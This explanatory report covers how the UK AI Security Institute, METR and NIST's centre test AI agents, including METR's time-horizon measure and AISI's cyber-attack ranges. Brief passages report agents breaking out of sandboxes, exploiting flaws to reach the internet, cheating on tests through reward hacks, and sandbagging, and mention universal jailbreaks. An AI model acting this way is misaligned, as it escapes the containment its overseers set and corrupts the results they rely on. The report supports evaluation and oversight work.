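# What the UK AI Security Institute, METR and NIST contribute to the safety of AI agents

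## The three bodies: what they are, who pays for them and what they can demand

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Most public knowledge about agents' risks comes from developers, the companies that train AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Three outside bodies also contribute to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and what risks follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's standards agency and has a small centre that tests AI models. All three rely on developers' cooperation for much of their work, and none can order a developer to hand over a model.

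### What a test of an agent involves

A chatbot takes a question and returns an answer. A researcher can test it by writing a thousand questions and marking the answers against a key, and a wrong answer does no harm by itself. An agent repairing a faulty program opens files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes some code, perhaps looks something up on the web, and tries again, for hundreds of steps if necessary. A small mistake at step ten may ruin everything after it, or the agent may notice the mistake and recover. An agent with a command line can also delete files, send messages or reach other computers in the middle of a test.

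To do any of this, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and so makes it an agent. Testers who build a weak scaffold will underestimate the model, because it may fail at tasks it could do with a better one. Testers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep it from affecting anything real, but the isolation sometimes fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples of agents exceeding their instructions, including by breaking out of sandboxes and exploiting software flaws to get onto the internet. METR also found that in some runs of its own tests, agents that appeared to succeed had cheated. Testers therefore have to review what the agent did as well as score what it delivered.

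An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, with set tasks and a rule for scoring them. One kind, a capability test, measures what an agent can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. Another kind, a behaviour test, measures what an agent chooses to do. Testers might give the agent an ordinary office task, leave a password within reach that it has no permission to use, and see whether the agent uses it. Both kinds of test can mislead. In a capability test, a model may perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had experimented with ways to detect this. A behaviour test loses much of its value if the model suspects that the situation is staged.

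In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it, while the findings can still change the model, its safeguards or the decision to release it. The developer must agree to share the unreleased model. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, because anyone can download and run its parameters, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw it.

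### Why knowledge from outside the developers matters

Developers decide which tests to run on their own models, how much effort to put into them, and which results to publish. Because they also profit from release, even an honest developer may have little reason to search for a result that would delay a launch. Readers can't easily check a developer's reports, since it may use its most capable models internally while outsiders know only what it writes about them.

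Garance Burke of the Associated Press contrasts AI safety with car safety in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). US government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. AI companies have instead made voluntary commitments, first under President Joe Biden and again in September 2026, when President Donald Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing".

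METR argues that outside knowledge is needed because warnings may come too late. Decision-makers might not see a danger coming, or some might see it but fail to agree on a response, and events could then move too quickly for anyone to catch up. METR therefore holds that the world needs early, evidence-based warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk.

A developer's finding can be better than an outsider's, because the developer knows how it trained the model and can test it for months, whereas an outside team may have only the access that the developer grants. Outside testers are useful because they have different incentives, but how useful depends on who pays them, how they obtained the model and who could keep them from publishing.

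### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government unit ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models). The government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of testing what each new kind of AI could do and sharing the results with the world. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, a change that Beaumont linked to a more focused remit.

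The AI Security Institute's remit is still wide. According to its *About* page, its researchers study how far AI systems can help with cyber-attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and how reliably models behave as intended. They also study whether people could keep control of a model that did not behave as intended, and whether a model could copy itself or manipulate people. The institute also writes software for testers. Other governments' institutes and independent evaluators have adopted Inspect, its free evaluation framework.

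AISI is legally part of a government department. Until the summer of 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up that department, and responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move brought the institute closer to political decisions. In late November 2026 its directors wrote directly to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the letter briefed Burnham on growing risks, and he asked the institute to publish it.

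AISI is by far the richest of the public testing bodies discussed here. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It can also draw on more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The British government's 2026 Budget added £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so that sum is a poor guide to AISI's own future budget.

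Some of the institute's senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, whom the government appointed vice-chair in September 2026, once led the governance team at OpenAI, and other leaders have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their backgrounds may make them sympathetic to the industry, but it is hard to see where else a government would find people who know how to test such models. AISI also recruits them on lower salaries than the private sector offers.

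AISI gets models through voluntary agreements. Beaumont wrote at the end of 2025 that its staff had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A research partnership with Google DeepMind, which began that autumn, covers shared data, joint publications and work on how to monitor a model's reasoning. The UK government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each with a commitment to work with AISI. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and normally create no legal duty.

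Developers benefit from letting AISI test their models. In work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. Companies would rather learn of these from AISI than through an attack. This explains why the arrangement has lasted without a legal requirement, though developers have less reason to accept tests whose results might embarrass them.

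### METR

METR dates from 2022, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article on Longterm Wiki. Beth Barnes founded it as ARC Evals, a team within the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and it later separated and took its present name. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts it from income tax. Its purpose is narrower than AISI's. It studies the most advanced agents to understand whether their developers are "on track to lose control of them". For most of its history it did this by measuring what agents can do on a computer. More recently its staff have also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and stop them.

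METR is small. Its website names about 25 technical staff, plus people in operations, policy and leadership. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a summary of charity data, lists revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million for 2025, with no single source providing half or more of the revenue. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists the same revenue for the 2024 fiscal year, so the year is uncertain. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026: measuring capabilities, assessing risk, and studying how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour.

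Nearly all of this money comes from donations. The donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, pooled funds, and individuals. METR also earns a small part of its income by giving technical assistance under contract to the European AI Office, the European Union's body for AI rules. AISI is also one of METR's donors, so agreement between the two is not fully independent.

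METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, a rule that METR's *Why donate?* repeats. The rule used to be looser. In an older forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such donations made up less than half of its funding.

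The one substantial exception to METR's separation from developers is that it accepts free access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text by which companies meter and charge for model use, and agents consume them in large numbers. METR uses the free tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Barnes listed free model access among the reasons why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". No developer pays METR's salaries, but one could make its work slower and more expensive by ending the arrangement. METR reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the remaining ones in its assessments of companies.

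METR gets access to unreleased models through agreements with individual companies. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and in early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at four developers. An older Alignment Forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, warned readers against calling this work an audit and said METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's access has deepened a great deal since then, but it still depends on the companies' permission and has no authority over them.

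### NIST and its testing centre

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies generally adopt by choice, and it does not regulate AI developers. The Biden administration announced NIST's AI testing centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

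According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Its job is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, some of them open-weight. It needed no agreement to assess one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

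Other parts of the remit fit less well with testing. The centre is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. Although AISI also works closely with companies and serves a government that wants growth from AI, the American centre has an explicit duty to promote the national industry whose products it evaluates.

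The federal government allocates the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget and less than METR's latest reported revenue. As of November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been told to also report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others argue it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

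### What they can demand

As of early December 2026, none of the three has statutory power to demand a model or stop a release. METR is a private charity, so it would not be expected to have such power. NIST's centre works through voluntary agreements. AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change this.

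Events in autumn 2026 showed how much AISI's access to new models depends on goodwill. In September Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations but not to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not be able to test these either. The reason, which the news site Politico had already reported, was that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official's explanation to Politico was "Because they're American companies". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before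 partners received the models.

The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a British newspaper report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. Seventeen days is a long interruption to pre-deployment testing, because the window for it may close when the model goes on sale.

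The White House's request was voluntary in form, yet it outweighed AISI's agreements while it lasted. The US executive has gone further than requests. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House can therefore hold up a release in practice, a power that NIST's testers do not share.

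Britain may yet legislate. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October 2026, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A few days earlier, however, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Burnham, set out the government's position, asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Burnham also called for an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks, but neither step obliges a company to submit a model.

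METR writes and publishes its own assessments, but companies control its access to their secrets and share them on condition that it protects them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. AISI and the US centre also hold company secrets, and they answer to governments, which have their own reasons to publish or withhold information.

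| | AISI | METR | NIST's centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Part of the UK Cabinet Office | Independent US charity | Part of NIST, a non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce |
| **Money** | £66 million a year from the UK government | Mostly donations, including some from AISI; no money from AI companies, but free tokens | $10 million a year from the US government |
| **Source of access** | Voluntary agreements with developers | Agreements with individual companies | Voluntary agreements with developers; public downloads of open-weight models |
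| **Who decides what it publishes** | AISI, under ministers | METR, within its confidentiality commitments to companies | The centre and NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |

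## METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Hours of human work are easier to picture than a score of 60% on a set of programming problems. The time horizon also matters for safety, because an agent that can finish longer tasks alone can do more, good or bad, before a person looks at its work.

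Measuring time horizons depends less on developers' goodwill than much of METR's other work. METR publishes horizons for models that are already public, and it has put its results and analysis code online. Several critics have used them to redo the calculation.

### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task may be to write a single function, and a longer one to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with instructions, a place for the answer and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

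In January 2026 METR introduced a suite of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR took the 170 tasks in the original suite, added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. Many come from HCAST, METR's own collection of computer tasks. Others come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with an eight-hour limit, and from a group of much shorter software tasks.

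Next, METR finds out how long the tasks take people. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks that had no usable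 measurements, for example because too few people succeeded.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, and runs the agent six independent times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs. Each run has a time limit and a token limit. METR checks whether the token limit was high enough, since an agent that runs out early looks weaker than it is. AISI, which tracks the length of cyber-attack tasks that agents can finish, has also found that results depend on the compute budget. Reviewers also look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent satisfied the marking program without really doing the task, and re-score them where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

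Finally METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. It assumes that the probability of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the ratio of h to t, so each doubling of task length has the same effect on the odds of success. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit the agent's results. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 variants of one exercise do not count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

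For example, a hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. For a one-hour task, h/t is 16 and its base-2 logarithm is 4, so the exponent is −2.4 and the success rate is about 92%. For a 64-hour task, h/t is one quarter, the logarithm is −2, and the success rate falls to about 23%. The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. This model would reach 80% on tasks of about 3.2 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

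The 80% horizon is weaker evidence than it may seem, because METR calculates it from the curve set by h and b rather than estimating it separately. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) points out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, which may then cross the 80% line at a shorter task length, even though the model has not become worse at anything. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

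An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, including tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. When a model attempted a task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. A two-hour task is therefore often one that such an agent can reliably do or reliably cannot do, and a user can't tell which from the horizon alone.

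### The trend up to mid-2026

In March 2025, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and applied it to models released since 2019. The models' horizons closely followed an exponential trend, doubling about every seven months. This trend fitted the data much better than growth by a fixed number of minutes a year. Progress has been faster since 2024, so the seven-month figure is now mainly of historical interest.

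The first large revision came with Time Horizon 1.1. In METR (2026), *Time Horizon 1.1*, the organisation re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new horizons lay within the old margins of error, but the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. So a change of tasks and testing software, with no change in the models, made the trend look noticeably steeper. (The new software was Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, which replaced a system METR had built itself.)

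GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours, and in February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By then the estimates had become very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

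The uncertainty was so large because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to locate the point where it fails half the time, and the suite had few that Opus 4.6 failed. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR acknowledged in its early 2026 progress report that even the expanded suite was "nearly saturated". In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

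The choice of statistical method also matters more when a suite is nearly saturated. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR describes a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace was to predict. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

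### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it to test public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update published on 20 November. The update focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D), which, according to its full title, "are getting harder to measure". If AI systems could do most AI R&D, AI progress might speed up beyond what outsiders could follow.

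The suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original, and some that are more open-ended. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate.

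A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January. The difference is weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR used different tasks and had more models to compare, but it does show that the second digit of any doubling time is unreliable. A work week of around 40 hours is well above Cotra's January forecast and well below her revised one, though neither forecast was for this task suite and the year is not quite over.

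Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. In one exercise, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Faisal says only that no model cleared the bar. That wording is safer to rely on, because an evaluation could miss METR's bar and still be of some use to a researcher.

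One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where a good choice may take months to recognise and experts may disagree about it. METR also uses programs to mark agents' work, which favours tasks with checkable answers, so the classic time horizon measures agents on the kind of work that their training suits best. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the move toward more creative evaluations was a welcome change and that he was not surprised that models fell short.

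The judgment tasks also have a drawback, because METR's staff had to decide what counted as a useful evaluation, and another group might have used a different standard. But the staff design evaluations professionally, and they would be the ones to use a good one.

### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data, which covers the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and 26 AI models. They applied item response theory, a statistical method used in many school exams, to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the same table of successes and failures. They then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a human needs.

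Over most of the range, the difficulty of a task for the models rises with the time it takes people, about as METR assumes. Between two and 30 minutes, however, difficulty barely rises, and tasks that take people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take three. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

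This correction mostly affects six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and moves some of their estimates outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures they used. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated the models' abilities without converting them to hours, the results followed METR's chart almost exactly.

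Their warning about longer tasks matters more now that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week. The human times in their data only go up to about 30 hours, so the data can't show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If 40-hour and 200-hour tasks turned out to be about equally hard for an AI, its horizon could jump from one to the other with little real progress. If difficulty rose steeply instead, real progress would barely lengthen the horizon.

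METR had anticipated part of this problem in its January 2026 note on limitations, where it wrote that a more flexible curve would be better than its two-number formula. It had kept the simpler formula partly to make its methods easy to understand. That is a reasonable choice for a public chart, and Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that METR lost little accuracy at the top of the range by making it.

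### The human times and the shortage of long tasks

The human times are less reliable than the formula. METR treats each task's time as exact, even if it rests on two or three successful attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.

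Some errors may push all the times in one direction, and these matter more. ErnestScribbler found that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individual contractors differ from one another. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR also discards failed attempts. People who gave up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

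METR thinks its human times are probably too long in another respect, because a contractor who sees a program for the first time needs longer than an engineer who works on it every day. A new employee or a freelancer could do a two-hour task in METR's suite in two hours, but someone familiar with the project might need much less. This does not simply cancel out the effect of the discarded failures, because the comparison is with a different kind of worker.

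The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the number of months between doublings unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would change the trend. ErnestScribbler names one possible error of this kind but could not test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better contractors, the times for long tasks would be too short, so the horizons of recent models would be too low and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

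Errors of this kind are hardest to rule out among the longest tasks, where METR has the fewest measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Measuring more is difficult because timing a 40-hour task with four people would mean hiring each for a full week, and some would fail. The horizons of the strongest models, which matter most for safety, therefore depend largely on estimates, so the warning about readings above 16 hours was fair. The longer tasks in the November suite address the lack of hard problems, but estimated human times have the same weakness there.

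### How far the trend can be trusted

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that the exponential trend is partly a product of METR's method, because once METR assumes this kind of curve, a new model needs to solve only a little more than the last one to stay on the line. METR also concentrates on models that it expects to push the frontier, and developers are trying to improve at the kind of task it uses, so in shash42's view the steady doubling follows "almost tautologically".

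The argument about the curve goes too far. A reader replied in a comment under the same post that many other curves fit the data reasonably well and give the same exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible method supports this. Their calculation of each horizon also does not use the release date, so it does not force later models to do better, and the line would go flat if new models stopped solving harder tasks.

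The point about developers is harder to dismiss, because a company that trains its models heavily on well-specified software tasks will raise their time horizons, perhaps without improving them as much at other work. METR looked for similar trends in other fields and found them, although the horizons differed a great deal. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the essay *Against the METR Graph*, objected in a comment at the news site Transformer that those other tests share the same faults: guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and developers who train for them. Tests that share a fault can give similar results that are all wrong. The method also works poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian recall that when METR tried it on questions about videos, the time a human needed was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed.

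Extending the line into the future is riskier still. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR has defended its exponential line, arguing that there was no sign of growth slowing and that a curve with a ceiling cannot be fitted reliably from its early part alone. Both positions can be right. An exponential is the simplest description of the data so far, but a good fit to seven years of models is weak evidence about the next two years.

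The trend is still useful for planning safety measures, even if the horizons are badly off. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold error in every one would shift the date when agents can finish tasks of a given length by only about a year. This assumes that the doubling continues at that rate, which Moss questions.

### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go while a person would build it in stages. An agent with a 40-hour horizon may therefore need far less than 40 hours to finish a task that takes a person that long, and an agent that runs for a week may achieve very little.

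The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or copies of a model could each solve one. METR has in mind something like repairing a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault, so the agent must remember what it has already tried.

The horizon doesn't measure what share of a job an agent can take over, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone who works an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge, and results that no program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on real tasks from the research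 group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The gap between test tasks and office work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google have published about agents' work inside the two companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, which he estimated using Epoch's index. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available in September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures implied roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

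This is a strong reason not to use the chart to predict what agents will do in a workplace, but a weaker criticism of the chart itself. Naam's figures for METR-style tasks are converted from another index, and they use the 80% level, where METR's method is weakest. The tasks also differ, because METR made sure that at least one person had completed each task in its original suites, while staff at a company may give an agent work that nobody could do as described. METR had already warned that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and even Naam's largest gap falls within that range.

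A time horizon also doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI. To calculate that, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its work and doing the rest by hand. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used evidence from inside the company to judge how much AI was speeding up research there.

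METR's list of models is also incomplete. When METR last updated the page for Time Horizon 1.1, several recent releases had no horizon listed, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR has limited staff and does not promise to cover every model.

Cotra raises a more basic doubt about whether time horizons still make sense for work that lasts weeks or months. Several people can't usefully share an hour-long search for one fault, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time. Cotra suspects that many large projects consist of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and assigning work to the others.

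Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding that their written plans do not capture. Dividing up a six-month project well enough for strangers to carry it out might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, and could keep far more detailed records than any human team. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year, but a team could finish in a month, would then count as a one-month task.

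## The UK institute's tests of AI agents on cyber-attacks

METR's time horizon mostly covers ordinary technical work. AISI uses a similar measure, along with other tests, for the more dangerous skill of breaking into computer systems. This skill can help a company find holes in its own network or help a criminal get into someone else's. In 2024 the best models could barely finish beginner exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). By May 2026 two models had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish.

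### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

Most of AISI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The agent has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a "flag", a secret string of characters. Each challenge is self-contained and tests a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does or exploiting a fault in a website.

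AISI sorts the challenges into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with less than a year of experience, while expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The number of challenges varies between studies. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026).

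A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent has to combine many such skills. AISI had two by spring 2026. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or a power station. The agent starts with network access on both ranges, so AISI does not test whether it could break in.

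A long sequence of steps is hard to complete even for an agent that is good at each one. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and could never retry, it would finish all of them only about 19% of the time. In practice agents can retry, so a range also tests whether they notice a failed step and recover. However, there are few ranges, and they are slow to run. AISI can average a model's results over dozens of challenges, but a range usually provides results from only ten attempts at a single scenario.

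### How AISI runs and scores a test

An agent passes a capture-the-flag challenge if it submits the right flag, and otherwise fails. On "The Last Ones", AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the agent completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up AISI used for 71 challenges and for this range. AISI ran five attempts at each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt at a challenge and 100 million per attempt on the range. The limits cover everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. The agent learns whether it has completed the task but gets no hints about partial progress.

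A long attack produces far more text than a model can take in at once. To let the agent continue, AISI's software replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes.

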